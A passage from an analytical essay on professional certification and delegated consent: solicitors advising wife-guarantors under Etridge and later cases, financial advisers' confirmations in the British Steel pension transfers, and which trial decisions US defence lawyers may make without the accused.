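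The House of Lords treated the two false statements differently because the solicitors had different clients. Mrs Etridge's solicitor acted for her as well as for the bank, so his failure to advise her was a matter between her and him. Mrs Wallace had never engaged hers. If her account was true, he was acting only for the bank, and the law treated the bank as knowing what he knew, which was that he had explained nothing to her.

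### Who bears the loss

Lord Nicholls said that a solicitor who advises a wife at the bank's request owes his duties to her alone, and that the bank neither controls nor hears what he tells her. He rejected the argument by counsel for several of the wives that the solicitor is the bank's agent because the bank wants the advice for its own protection. So if the solicitor advises her badly, the bank keeps its security and she must sue him. The bank proceeds at its own risk only if it knows that she hasn't had proper advice, or knows facts from which it should have realised this.

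A guarantor who sues her solicitor may not recover her loss. Mrs Etridge's solicitors admitted that they had failed in their duty, but the judge awarded her only £2 because he concluded from her evidence that she would have signed even after a full explanation. In another of the appeals, Mrs Kenyon-Brown sued a solicitor who had noted at the time that she was "happy to go along with it" and didn't want him to go into detail. She could not contradict his note, and the House of Lords found for the solicitor.

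Writing about the Court of Appeal's decision before the Lords ruled, Wong (2000) argued in *Legal Advice for Vulnerable Sureties* that responsibility was passing from banks to solicitors, who would either advise more wives not to sign or charge more for the extra work. The Lords' core minimum requires less of solicitors than the Court of Appeal did, but it leaves the liability with them.

### "A charade"

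The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was often "perfunctory in the extreme" and that everyone, including the banks, knew it. They said independent advice was "a fiction" and the system "a charade" that did little for a wife who misunderstood the risk or whose husband was coercing her.

Lord Nicholls replied that anything much stronger would be disproportionate. To certify that a wife was free from undue influence, a solicitor would have to question her about her marriage. Many wives would be outraged, solicitors lacked the means to find out the truth, and the husband would have to pay for it. He called this "intrusive, inconclusive and expensive" and wouldn't impose it on every couple to protect what was "presumably a small minority".

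This is a good answer to the demand that solicitors certify freedom as well as understanding, but it rests partly on a guess, because nobody had counted the wives whose husbands had wronged them or the solicitors who had advised them badly. Court cases can't supply those numbers, since they arise only when a loan goes wrong and the wife contests the guarantee. Regulators have since measured bad advice on pension transfers.

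The proportionality argument is also weaker against more modest safeguards, such as a solicitor who doesn't act for the husband. Lord Nicholls decided that the benefit of this didn't justify the cost, and added that some wives would prefer a family solicitor they knew. Yet National Westminster Bank's instructions, which one of its managers had known since 1988, already told staff to ensure that the solicitor wasn't also acting for the borrower, although a partner in the same firm could advise. The instructions also called for advice on whether the underlying business proposal was viable. Lord Hobhouse quoted them to show that the new procedure required no more than a major bank had thought practical 13 years earlier. As Wong observed, a solicitor acting for both spouses may have to disclose to the wife what he must keep confidential for the husband.

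Lord Hobhouse criticised past practice more harshly than Lord Nicholls did. Banks had instructed solicitors, denied responsibility when those solicitors did nothing, and still held wives to their signatures. He said the law had accommodated lenders by adopting "a fiction which nullifies the equitable principle". He quoted another judge, Sir Peter Millett, who had described the bank's belief in the advice as "an assumption which the bank almost always knows to be false". Lord Hobhouse thought an unlimited guarantee should itself make a bank suspicious, because no adviser looking after the wife would want her to sign one. He still supported the new procedure, and expected that if banks followed it, a wife would have "a reasonable chance of receiving the protection she may need".

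### A dissent written nine years later

The legal scholar Rosemary Auchmuty wrote *Judgment* (2010), the opinion she might have given as another judge in the case, for a book of feminist judgments. She welcomes the new procedure but would have decided the Etridge, Gill and Coleman appeals for the wives. She questions the premise that business must have easy access to money secured on family homes, and argues that "some of the burden must fall on those who seek to gain the most." Lenders, she writes, had long threatened to restrict credit if courts asked more of them, but had never done so.

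Auchmuty's best argument concerns Mrs Gill. The bank was lending Mr Gill £100,000, but his wife and her solicitor both thought the figure was £36,000. The bank hadn't told the solicitor the true amount. Auchmuty compares him to a junior doctor who obtains a patient's consent without knowing the operation is unusually dangerous. A relying party that keeps the adviser ignorant shouldn't benefit from his certificate. Lord Scott acknowledged that disclosure would have prevented the misunderstanding, and the new procedure requires it. He still found for the bank, because the charge had no upper limit and Mrs Gill's lawyers had based her case on undue influence rather than the wrong figure.

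In Mrs Etridge's case, Auchmuty points out that the bank released the money without waiting for the solicitor's certificate, so it can hardly have relied on it. She also attacks the £2 award, arguing that nobody could know what Mrs Etridge would have done with proper advice because she never had the chance to choose. Pulling out would have cost the couple their £50,505 deposit, but they could have rented a home and avoided a much larger loss. That is plausible, although the judge who found that Mrs Etridge would have signed anyway had heard her give evidence. The award does show how little a wife may recover for losing the chance to decide if a court thinks she would have decided the same way.

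### A loan that was only partly joint

The *Etridge* procedure applies to guarantees. When a couple borrow jointly, the bank normally doesn't need to do anything, because both appear to benefit. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the loan was part guarantee and part joint borrowing.

Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with a builder, Mr Bishop, in 2011. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) values her mortgage-free home at £600,000 and her savings at about £150,000. Mr Bishop persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, which already had a charge on it. In 2013 they remortgaged it for £384,000. The bank understood that the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy a property to let, and it required Mr Bishop to clear a £25,000 car loan and £14,500 on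 his credit card. He actually used the money to pay off the mortgage and to pay his former wife. The relationship ended and he moved out, leaving her with no savings and, according to No5's *Case Digest July 2025 No. 10* (2025), a pension too small to cover the repayments. The bank sued for possession in 2021.

The trial judge found that Mr Bishop had used undue influence, but three courts held that the bank was not on inquiry. The Court of Appeal considered whether the loan as a whole was, as a matter of fact and degree, for his purposes or for joint purposes. His debts accounted for £39,500, about a tenth of the total, so the court treated the loan as joint.

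The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2025 and set a bright-line test. A lender is on inquiry if, on the face of a non-commercial loan, more than a trivial part of it will pay off the debts of only one borrower. Lady Simler reasoned that a wife who takes on her husband's debt for nothing in return runs the same risk whether or not they also borrow something together. The lender can see from the application that the loan will pay off one borrower's debts, but it usually can't see who will benefit from the money. Because the bank hadn't followed the *Etridge* procedure, Ms Waller-Edwards could have the remortgage set aside against it.

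The test is easy to apply because it does not depend on what really happened, but this can also work against the person it protects. If the application had mentioned only the old mortgage and the property to let, the bank would have had no duty to her, even though Mr Bishop would have misused the money in the same way.

### Ten guarantees and five certificates

*Waller-Edwards* settled when a lender must act. Six months later, in December 2025, the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland was divided in *Excel-A-Rate Business Services Ltd v Blaney* on whether a lender must always obtain a solicitor's certificate. Carmel Blaney had signed ten guarantees in a year for the debts of her husband's company. She had also signed a deed that put the lender's claim on the family home ahead of her own 35 per cent interest. The majority found that her husband had obtained every signature by undue influence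 and that the lender was on inquiry each time, so whether each document bound her depended on what the lender had done.

| Document | What the lender did | Did it bind her? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees 1 to 4 and the deed | Obtained a solicitor's confirmation | Yes |
| Guarantees 5 and 6 | Sent the terms and urged her to take advice; she replied that she had | Yes |
| Guarantee 9 | Sent the terms and urged her to take advice; she replied that she had not | Yes |
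| Guarantees 7, 8 and 10 | Sent no such letter | No |

The majority held that a certificate was one of several ways for a lender to show that it had taken reasonable steps, while Lord Justice McCloskey considered it the only way. Solicitors had advised Mrs Blaney on similar documents in late 2017, so for some later guarantees it was enough for the lender to send her the terms and urge her to take advice again. The majority also held that a judge may examine the quality of the advice when deciding whether it freed the wife from her husband's influence, but not when deciding whether the lender could trust the certificate.

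This flexibility is hard to reconcile with the UK Supreme Court's statement that a lender on inquiry doesn't face a sliding scale of lesser and greater steps. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland answered that the Supreme Court was deciding when lenders are on inquiry, not how they may discharge the duty. The ruling on Guarantee 9 is the hardest to defend. The majority found that Mrs Blaney signed it under her husband's influence, but held her to it partly because she had decided to go without advice. The same influence could probably also have led her to tick the box declining a solicitor.

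## A financial adviser's confirmation before a worker gives up a pension

Lord Nicholls could only guess how often solicitors advised wives badly. British pension law relies on a similar confirmation from a financial adviser, and in one large case a regulator later graded the advice.

A defined-benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life, based on the worker's salary and years of service, and the employer carries the investment risk. A defined-contribution pension is a pot of money that can shrink or run out. Many workers who have not yet retired can give up the guaranteed income in exchange for a lump sum, called the transfer value, which the old scheme pays into a new defined-contribution pension.

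The swap became more attractive in April 2015, when people aged 55 and over gained more freedom to spend defined-contribution savings as they liked. To protect them, Parliament made regulated financial advice compulsory for anyone giving up benefits worth more than £30,000. The worker is the principal, the adviser is the intermediary, and the relying party is the old scheme's trustees, who may not release the money until they have the adviser's confirmation.

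### What the trustees must check

Section 48 of the *Pension Schemes Act 2015* requires trustees to check that the member has received "appropriate independent advice" before paying the transfer. The Act defines this as advice from an authorised independent adviser that meets any further requirements in regulations, so "appropriate" is not itself a test of quality. The regulations, *The Pension Schemes Act 2015 (Transitional Provisions and Appropriate Independent Advice)* (2015), require the advice to be specific to the type of transaction the member proposes.

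The adviser confirms in writing that he has advised the member on the transfer and has permission to give such advice. He includes his firm's reference number and the names of the member and the scheme. The member normally has three months from receiving her valuation to give this confirmation to the trustees, who then look up the firm on a public register. If they skip the check, they risk a civil penalty, but the transfer remains valid.

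The confirmation does not show what the adviser recommended. The Pensions Regulator's guidance, *DB to DC transfers and conversions* (2015), tells trustees that they are not responsible for checking what the advice was or whether the member is following it, and that they should not ask for a copy. As with the house buyer's certificate, an adviser can sign truthfully even if he told the member to stay in the scheme.

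The trustees, like the wife's bank, rely on a document without checking its substance. But the adviser has a heavier duty than the wife's solicitor, because he has to judge the transaction as well as explain it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advisers, requires him to start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable and lets him recommend one only if he can clearly demonstrate that it is in the client's best interests.

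### Steelworkers with a deadline

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) describes what happened when thousands of people needed this advice at once. The scheme had about 130,000 members and belonged to Tata Steel UK, which reported losses of £2 billion over five years. In August 2017 regulators approved the key terms of a plan to separate the company from the scheme.

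Members had from October until 22 December 2017 to choose whether to join a new scheme with similar benefits but smaller future increases, or stay in the old one. The old scheme was about to enter the Pension Protection Fund, which rescues the pensions of failed employers but usually pays somewhat less. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up benefits but had not yet drawn them could also transfer out altogether. They were advised to submit their paperwork by 16 February 2018.

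An average of 166 members a year had transferred out over the previous ten years. This time 7,834 left, taking £2.8 billion, and about 95 per cent of them had received advice from a regulated firm. The average transfer value was £365,000. Offers had risen sharply after April 2017, when the trustees moved to safer investments and the scheme's actuaries lowered the discount rate, which is used to convert future payments into today's money. A payment of £10,000 due in 20 years is worth £4,564 today at a rate of 4 per cent a year, but £5,537 at 3 per cent. A lower rate could therefore raise an offer by about a fifth even though the member's pension was unchanged.

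One member, whom the National Audit Office calls John, had worked at the company for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. In June 2017 an adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer. The adviser asked nothing about his finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his pension had lost £80,000.

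### How the regulator graded the advice

In June 2018 the FCA began a long review of transfer advice. Its assessors examined the adviser's evidence, calculations and recommendation. They graded a file "unclear" if it lacked the information they needed to judge the advice. Independent experts and the advice firms later reviewed other British Steel cases.

| Who graded the advice | Cases | Unsuitable | Unclear |
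|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, wider market | 377 | 17% | 28% |
| FCA, British Steel | 192 | 47% | 32% |
| Independent experts, British Steel | 262 | 63% | Not given |
| Firms reviewing their own British Steel advice | 2,186 | 49% | 2% |

The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) puts the unsuitable share at 46 per cent rather than 47. The FCA reviewed more files in 2021, which probably explains the change. The difference is well within the margin of error in any case. If the 192 files had been a random sample, that margin would have been

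1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 192) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points either way.

More seriously, the sample was probably not random. The 192 files came from 28 of the roughly 369 firms that had advised members. In a letter rejecting former members' complaints, the FCA (2024) said that the evidence it held by January 2020 came only from higher-risk firms and that it had not considered this evidence representative. The 47 per cent may therefore be too high for British Steel advice as a whole.

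The unclear files could instead raise the figure. If all of them contained unsuitable advice, the unsuitable share of the sample would be 79 per cent. If they split in the same proportions as the files assessors could grade, it would be 69 per cent. The FCA (2026) nevertheless estimated that 54 per cent of the advice was suitable, but that figure included all the advice it had not estimated to be unsuitable. Assessors could confirm that the advice was suitable in only 21 per cent of the 192 files.

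The firms' own reviews lend the 54 per cent some support, since they chased up missing information and still rated 49 per cent of cases suitable. But the firms were judging their own advice and had to pay for losses from any they rated unsuitable, and some of the riskiest firms had already collapsed. Their finding that another 49 per cent of cases were unsuitable is more telling, because it went against their financial interest.

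These figures all describe the advice, so the confirmations could still have been accurate in almost every case. The figures also don't show whether compulsory advice did more good than harm, because nobody knows how many members would have transferred without it. The FCA estimates that 79 per cent of members who took advice went on to transfer, so advice can have stopped at most about a fifth of them.

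### Why so much of the advice was bad

Most advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred, an arrangement known as contingent charging. This gave them a financial reason to recommend transfers, even though the rules told them to presume a transfer unsuitable. Suppose an adviser sees ten members, does £2,000 of work on each case, and charges £6,000 for each transfer that goes ahead. If he recommends all ten transfers, he makes a profit of £40,000. If he finds that only two are suitable, he loses £8,000. He needs at least four transfers to cover his costs. A flat fee of £3,000 per member would give him a profit of £10,000 regardless of what he recommended.

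Contingent fees cannot fully explain the unsuitable advice at British Steel, because they were also common in the wider market, where the FCA graded only 17 per cent of the advice unsuitable. The British Steel deadline probably explains part of the difference. Members distrusted their employer, had little experience of pension decisions, and heard rumours that the Pension Protection Fund would cost them dearly. Many needed an adviser to slow them down, but the advisers were also in a hurry. Some used standard templates instead of considering each member's circumstances, and gave more weight to the member's wish to leave than to the income she would need in retirement. Third parties introduced members to advisers in 30 per cent of the transfers, and consumer representatives described people approaching workers outside the plant with offers of a free meal.

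The firms were also small and hard for the FCA to watch. Of the 369 firms, 235 advised on fewer than ten British Steel transfers each, and only five were large enough to have regular contact with the FCA. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who independently reviews complaints about the financial regulators, found that nothing limited how much of this risky business a firm could take on relative to its capital. A single bad transfer could create a liability far greater than a small firm's reserves.

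Nobody combined the information that would have revealed the problem. The trustees and their administrators knew how many members were asking to leave, but they answered to The Pensions Regulator, which did not collect those numbers as they came in. The FCA supervised the advisers but had no power to demand the trustees' records. Its staff visited the administrators in November and December 2017 but did not get a full list of advisers, because the administrators updated their data by hand and had a backlog of applications. The Complaints Commissioner pointed out that the FCA could have written to every firm with permission to advise on transfers to ask whether it was advising steelworkers.

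The advice requirement may have made everyone less watchful. The Pensions Regulator, the steelworkers' union and the scheme's administrators told the National Audit Office that they had expected it to prevent harm. In December 2017 the trustees, with the regulators' help, wrote to about 12,000 members who had asked for a quotation. The letter urged caution, warned about investment scams and reminded members that they must take advice, but it did not warn them that the advice might be bad.

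### Who paid for the losses

A member who had transferred could not rejoin the old scheme, so her only remedy was compensation. She had to complain to her adviser first and could then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the adviser's firm had failed, she could claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which other financial firms fund through a levy.

By early 2022 only a quarter of those advised to transfer had complained to either body. Some knew their adviser socially, and others blamed themselves or were unsure whether the advice had been bad. In a union survey in December 2017, 263 of the 288 members who answered the question believed their adviser had their best interests at heart. The union's members do not represent everyone in the scheme, but the result suggests that many people could not recognise bad advice.

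Waiting to complain could cost a worker money. An adviser's professional indemnity insurance covers complaints made during the year of the policy, not advice given during it. After the scandal, some insurers refused to cover British Steel advice at all, and many firms could not pay claims themselves. The FCA wanted 45 high-risk firms to review their past advice, and 17 of them entered insolvency proceedings. Another 11 firms became insolvent during a later compensation exercise.

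The compensation scheme calculated an average loss of £82,600 for the members whose claims it had resolved by January 2022. Individual losses ranged from nothing to £489,000. The scheme could pay at most £50,000 if the firm had failed before April 2019, or £85,000 if it had failed later. As a result, 263 people missed out on £18 million of the compensation they were due, an average of about £68,000 each. John did better than most of them, receiving £74,000.

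In February 2023 the FCA began a redress scheme that made firms review their British Steel advice without waiting for a complaint. If the advice was unsuitable, the firm owed

cost today of buying the lost pension income − value of the new pension pot,

or nothing if the pot was worth more. The cost of buying a guaranteed income had fallen by then. Suppose a member had a pot of £400,000. If replacing her old pension cost £480,000, she would receive £80,000, but if the price later fell to £390,000, she would receive nothing for the same bad advice. In about 70 per cent of the unsuitable cases under the scheme, the calculation showed no loss.

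By 2024, at least 1,870 former members had been offered a total of more than £100 million, while an estimated 1,744 others had received unsuitable advice but no offer. The FCA reasons that this second group has not lost out, because their pension pots could buy the income they gave up. That fairly measures financial loss on the day of the calculation, but a member who keeps the money invested still carries a risk that her employer used to carry. The Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* concluded that steelworkers had not been put back in the position they would have been in.

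### Banning the contingent fee

The FCA banned contingent charging from 1 October 2020, with limited exceptions. Advisers must now normally charge the same whether or not they recommend a transfer. The FCA also raised the qualifications it requires of transfer specialists, began collecting more data from firms, and agreed with The Pensions Regulator and other bodies in 2019 to share warnings earlier.

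The main objection to the ban is that it makes advice harder to get. A worker whose savings are nearly all in her pension may not have £3,000 to pay for advice to keep it. The law still requires advice for larger pensions, so a worker who cannot afford it or find an adviser cannot transfer hers, even if transferring would suit her. National Audit Office figures show that the market for this advice shrank.

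| Year to September | People advised | Share advised to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 34,646 | 64% |
| 2018 | 102,392 | 69% |
| 2020 | 53,475 | 58% |
| 2021, the first year of the ban | 32,134 | 63% |

The number of people receiving advice had almost halved before the ban began, so the ban cannot be the only cause of the decline. The cost of insurance had risen from between 1 and 1.5 per cent of a firm's turnover to between 3 and 6 per cent. The number of firms with permission to give this advice fell from 3,068 in 2018 to 2,411 in 2020, and then to 1,160 by January 2022.

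Advisers recommended a transfer slightly more often after the ban than in the year before it. This doesn't show that the ban failed, because people who must pay for advice either way may seek it only if they already have good reason to think a transfer would suit them, and the figures don't show how much of the later advice was suitable. Even when fees for the initial advice are equal, an adviser may still earn continuing charges for looking after the money once it has moved.

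### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner upheld a complaint from 189 former members that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". She found that the FCA had known the risks of contingent charging and weak qualifications before the steelworkers had to choose, and should have acted sooner. The FCA rejected the finding the same day, saying that it could not change major rules without consultation and a cost-benefit analysis, and that a sudden ban might have left steelworkers unable to get advice.

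That is a reasonable defence of not banning the fees in autumn 2017, when members needed an adviser's confirmation within months, but a less convincing one for the three years that followed. The FCA's reviews of 2015 to 2017 had already found 17 per cent of transfer advice unsuitable and another 36 per cent unclear, while about 90 per cent of other pension advice was suitable.

Compensation for bad transfer advice has kept falling. Professional Pensions' *DB transfer redress payments projected to fall to record lows in Q3* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy First Actuarial for transfers generally, not only those from British Steel.

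Trustees still do not have to find out what the adviser recommended. Knowing this would have made little difference in the British Steel cases that the FCA graded, because those advisers had recommended the transfer. To catch their mistakes, someone would have had to redo the work, and the FCA spent about £6.7 million on its file review and related investigations. Disclosure would matter more for "insistent customers", who transfer against their adviser's recommendation. In August 2025 the FCA agreed to look into whether there are problems with firms that accept these customers' pension transfers (FCA, 2025).

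## Which rights a defence lawyer can give up for an accused person

A criminal defence lawyer can commit his client to a choice the client has never heard of. By contrast, the house buyer, the wife and the steelworker all signed for themselves, and the professional certified only that he had advised them. In a criminal case, the accused person is the principal, the lawyer is the intermediary, and the judge and prosecutor are the relying parties.

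American courts limit this power by letting the lawyer make only some of the decisions in a criminal case alone and requiring the accused to make the others personally. Justice Kennedy explained the reasons for this division in *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which the accused may not have known that his lawyer was making a decision.

### A question put only to the lawyer

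In 2004 federal prosecutors in Texas charged Homero Gonzalez, a Mexican citizen, with drug offences. Before jury selection, a magistrate judge called the lawyers to the bench and asked whether they consented to her running it. Gonzalez's lawyer replied, "Yes, your Honor, we are." The magistrate judge then asked whether Gonzalez was present and needed an interpreter, and the lawyer said yes to both. Gonzalez spoke only Spanish, and the hearing was in English, according to the Harvard Law Review's *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2008). Nobody asked Gonzalez whether he consented. A district judge took over for the trial, and the jury found Gonzalez guilty on all five counts. On appeal he argued for the first time that the court had needed his own consent.

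District judges hold office for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, while magistrate judges serve eight-year terms and the district judges decide whether to reappoint them. Under earlier rulings, a magistrate judge may select the jury for a serious criminal trial only if both sides consent. If she does so over the defence's objection, the accused can get a new trial without showing that this affected the outcome.

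The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by eight votes to one. It assumed Gonzalez had not heard or not understood the exchange, and held that his lawyer's consent was enough. Kennedy reasoned that the lawyer was better placed to choose. The judge who runs jury selection decides what to ask and how formally to ask it, so a lawyer can consider which judge suits his own approach. Explaining this to the client could take a long time, might only confuse him, and could distract the lawyer from more pressing work. Kennedy also thought the client needed little extra protection, because Gonzalez had conceded that magistrate judges are competent and impartial, and the district judge could have corrected any mistake the defence objected to.

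Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that magistrate judges had no power to select juries in such trials at all. He also pointed out that Congress requires a magistrate judge to "carefully explain" the accused's right to a district judge and obtain his express consent before trying even a misdemeanour, a less serious offence. Kennedy replied that a different provision governed jury selection, and that selecting a jury differs from running a whole trial. He may have read the statute correctly, but the misdemeanour rule shows that judges can ask the accused for consent without seriously disrupting the courts. Gonzalez had appeared in court six times before jury selection, so someone could have asked him for his.

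### The two lists

In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Supreme Court gave the accused the final say on whether to plead guilty, give up a jury, testify or appeal. Courts treat almost every other decision as strategic or tactical and leave it to the lawyer (Berger, 2016). The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(a) similarly requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and, in a criminal case, about how to plead, whether to give up a jury and whether to testify.

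| Decision | Supreme Court | Model Rule 1.2(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Plead guilty | Accused | Accused |
| Give up a jury | Accused | Accused |
| Testify | Accused | Accused |
| Appeal | Accused | Not listed separately |
| Go without a lawyer | Accused | Not listed separately |
| Trial dates, objections, arguments, witnesses | Lawyer | Lawyer, who must consult the client about means |

The duty to consult is wider than what the Court required in *Gonzalez*. The *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, which use the same wording on criminal cases, require a lawyer to consult the client about how to pursue the client's objectives. They also let the lawyer take any action the client has implicitly authorised by hiring the lawyer.

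Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must address the accused in person rather than rely on the lawyer's word, go through the rights he is giving up, and check that he is pleading voluntarily. Connecticut's highest court has extended this kind of questioning to defendants who give up the right to testify, as Accurso reports in *Connecticut Supreme Court Announces Trial Courts, Prospectively, Must Canvass Defendants*. By contrast, the house seller and the wife's bank needed only a document from a solicitor.

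Some decisions left to the lawyer can settle a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Defendant's Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence* lists which jurors to select, which motions to file and which witnesses to present as the lawyer's decisions. A motion to exclude an unlawfully obtained confession may be the accused person's only real chance of an acquittal, yet the lawyer can decide not to file it.

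### A trial date 99 days too late

Michael Hill was in prison in Ohio when New York sought to try him for murder and robbery. He demanded a trial within 180 days, as an agreement covering 48 states allowed him to do. The lawyers met to fix a date on 9 January 1995, after 167 of those days had passed. The prosecutor mentioned 1 May, 112 days away, and Hill's lawyer said, "That will be fine, Your Honor."

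In April, Hill asked the court to dismiss the charges because the deadline for trying him had passed. If he was right, New York could never try him for these crimes. The judge refused, and a jury convicted him. New York's highest court then ordered the dismissal, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order in *New York v. Hill* (2000).

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that only the lawyer could tell whether a delay would help the defence, or whether the defence would be ready sooner. He wrote that courts set dates so often that asking the accused each time "would consume time to no apparent purpose". He also worried that defendants would accept a late date and then use it to escape trial. The lawyer had agreed to one specified delay, and Scalia did not decide whether the lawyer could have given up the deadline altogether in advance.

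The ruling is less harsh than it seems, because the lawyer could not have obtained a dismissal on 9 January. If he had objected, the judge would probably have found a date within the remaining 13 days or looked for a good reason to extend the deadline. With his six words, the lawyer gave up an earlier trial, which most defence lawyers can do without. Hill could have gained more only if the court had failed to notice the problem.

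### A client who said nothing

Joe Elton Nixon confessed to a murder in Florida in 1984, and the other evidence against him was overwhelming. His public defender, Michael Corin, offered guilty pleas in return for a life sentence, but the prosecutors refused to drop the death penalty. In an American capital trial, the jury first decides whether the accused is guilty and then hears evidence about the sentence. Corin planned to admit the killing in the first phase so that the jurors would trust him in the second, when he would ask them to spare Nixon's life because of his mental illness.

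Corin explained the plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither agreed nor objected. Corin later said that lawyers often have to decide "because the client does nothing", according to the judgment on FindLaw. By the second day of jury selection, Nixon was undressing and threatening to make the guards shoot him, and he missed most of the trial. Corin called eight witnesses at the sentencing stage, and the jury recommended death after deliberating for about three hours.

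Nixon's lawyer, Corin, admitted his client's guilt at trial. Florida's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it thought the admission amounted to a guilty plea, which a court cannot infer from silence. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because Nixon had kept rights that a guilty plea would have ended. The prosecution still had to prove its case with admissible evidence, and Corin could cross-examine witnesses and object to exhibits. A lawyer may follow a reasonable strategy if he has explained it to the client and the client does not respond.

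The Court held that once Corin had consulted Nixon, he did not need Nixon's express consent to admit his guilt. Nixon's silence therefore left the decision with Corin, though the Court did not treat it as consent. One reason to accept this holding is that barring the admission would have forced Corin to contest Nixon's guilt, a strategy that Corin thought was worse and that Nixon had not agreed to either.

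Still, silence is weak evidence of what a client wants. Corin himself told the jury that Nixon had a low IQ and possible brain damage, and a man with those impairments may say nothing because he can't follow the explanation. *Nixon* at least requires the lawyer to explain an important choice before acting on the client's silence. In *Gonzalez* the Court accepted the lawyer's consent with no evidence that he had explained anything, so Gonzalez's failure to object shows almost nothing about what he wanted.

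### A client who objected

Robert McCoy faced the death penalty in Louisiana for killing his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He said he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, found the evidence overwhelming and decided, like Corin, to admit the killings and try to save his client's life. McCoy was furious and tried to dismiss English two days before the trial, but the judge refused and told English that the trial decisions were English's to make.

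McCoy's lawyer, English, told the jury that McCoy had "committed three murders". McCoy protested to the judge that English was selling him out, and later testified that he was innocent. The jury returned three death verdicts.

In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg, who had also written *Nixon*, distinguished a client's objectives from the means of achieving them. McCoy's lawyer, English, aimed to avoid execution, and admitting guilt may have been the best way to do that, but McCoy wanted an acquittal. A person might prefer a tiny chance of freedom to life in prison, or might care most about not admitting that he killed members of his family. Once McCoy had made his objective clear, English could not admit guilt against his wishes.

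Justice Alito, dissenting, said that English had admitted only that McCoy killed the victims, and had denied that McCoy had the intent required for first-degree murder. McCoy's new lawyer conceded that English could have argued only about intent, without mentioning the killings. Alito thought the practical difference would have been negligible, because the jurors would have understood what the silence meant.

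He is probably right about the jurors, but a man who insists that he did not kill his family may care a great deal whether his own lawyer tells a courtroom that he did, even if the verdict is the same. Alito raised a more difficult problem about how far the new right extends. It is a crime for a convicted felon to possess a gun, and prosecutors can usually prove the earlier conviction with a certified record. Alito asked whether a lawyer must go along with a client who insists on denying that conviction on frivolous grounds. Ginsburg said that *McCoy* did not concern strategic disputes about conceding an element of an offence, which leaves Alito's question open.

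### Expertise, speed and gravity

Kennedy's main argument for the lawyer's authority is expertise. In most cases, he wrote, the lawyer will understand procedural choices better than the client, "or at least the law should so assume". As with the wives' guarantees, court cases cannot show how often the assumption is wrong, and a client who never hears of a choice cannot complain about it. Expertise also does not explain why the accused gets to decide anything. If it settled the matter, the plea would be one of the first decisions given to the lawyer, because an experienced lawyer can compare the prosecutor's offer with the likely result of a trial far better than most clients can.

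The argument from speed is sound during the trial, when a lawyer has only a second or two to object before a witness answers and no time to consult his client. It is weaker for choices that arise earlier. Hill's lawyer agreed to a date nearly four months away and could have asked for a day to consult him. Corin had months, and used some of that time to explain his plan.

The gravity of a decision does not determine whether the accused or the lawyer makes it. The lawyer alone decides whether to cross-examine the only eyewitness, which is often a graver matter than whether to have a jury, a decision reserved to the accused. The usual reason for reserving some decisions to the accused is that they are grave and personal, and Raz's independence condition supports this for a choice such as whether to admit a crime.

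Ginsburg's distinction between objectives and means works better. Legal training doesn't equip a lawyer to decide whether his client should risk execution for a small chance of acquittal. This explains why the accused decides on the plea and the appeal, and perhaps on testifying, since some people want to tell their own story whatever the consequences. It doesn't explain as well why the accused decides whether to have a jury, because many defendants presumably want whichever of a judge or jury is more likely to acquit them, and a lawyer can answer that question about means better than they can.

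### Justice Scalia's objection

Scalia agreed in *Gonzalez* that the lawyer's consent was enough, but he rejected the distinction between tactical and fundamental rights. He argued that giving up any right can be a tactical decision. Pleading guilty, for example, is highly tactical because it usually means weighing an offer against the odds at trial. He also found no test for which rights are fundamental. If every constitutional right is, then the right to confront witnesses should be too, yet lawyers can waive it. He added that no ruling had depended on the distinction, apart from the right to a lawyer, which someone without a lawyer can only waive in person. Thomas also thought that the earlier cases gave little guidance.

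Scalia would have let lawyers waive every waivable right except the right to a lawyer, unless a statute or court rule required the accused to take part. His proposal is clearer than the Court's test, and the accused would still make his own plea in federal court, because a court rule requires it. But an accused person would lose protection whenever lawmakers had failed to foresee a problem. Congress wrote a detailed procedure for consenting to misdemeanour trials before magistrate judges, but none for jury selection in more serious trials. The Supreme Court had unanimously concluded in 1989 that Congress never meant magistrate judges to oversee jury selection in those trials. Under Scalia's rule, Gonzalez would lose because Congress had not regulated something it had not expected.

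Scalia's criticism of the labels is persuasive, and *McCoy* partly supports it, since Ginsburg relied instead on the difference between objectives and means. She also quoted his remark, which reflects ordinary agency law, that a lawyer who acts over his client's objection loses his authority for that act.

However, courts do not apply it to everything a defence lawyer does. In *Jones*, the Court let an appointed lawyer leave out arguments his client wanted to make on appeal. In *Brookhart v. Janis* (1966), a lawyer had agreed to a shortened trial, without full proof of guilt, for a client who refused to plead guilty. Justice Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that a lawyer may make tactical choices despite a client's "explicit disapproval", but he thought this agreement went too far because it almost amounted to a guilty plea. In *Gonzalez*, the Court declined to decide what would happen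 if a client promptly objected to his lawyer's choice of judge.

### Why a bad choice is hard to undo

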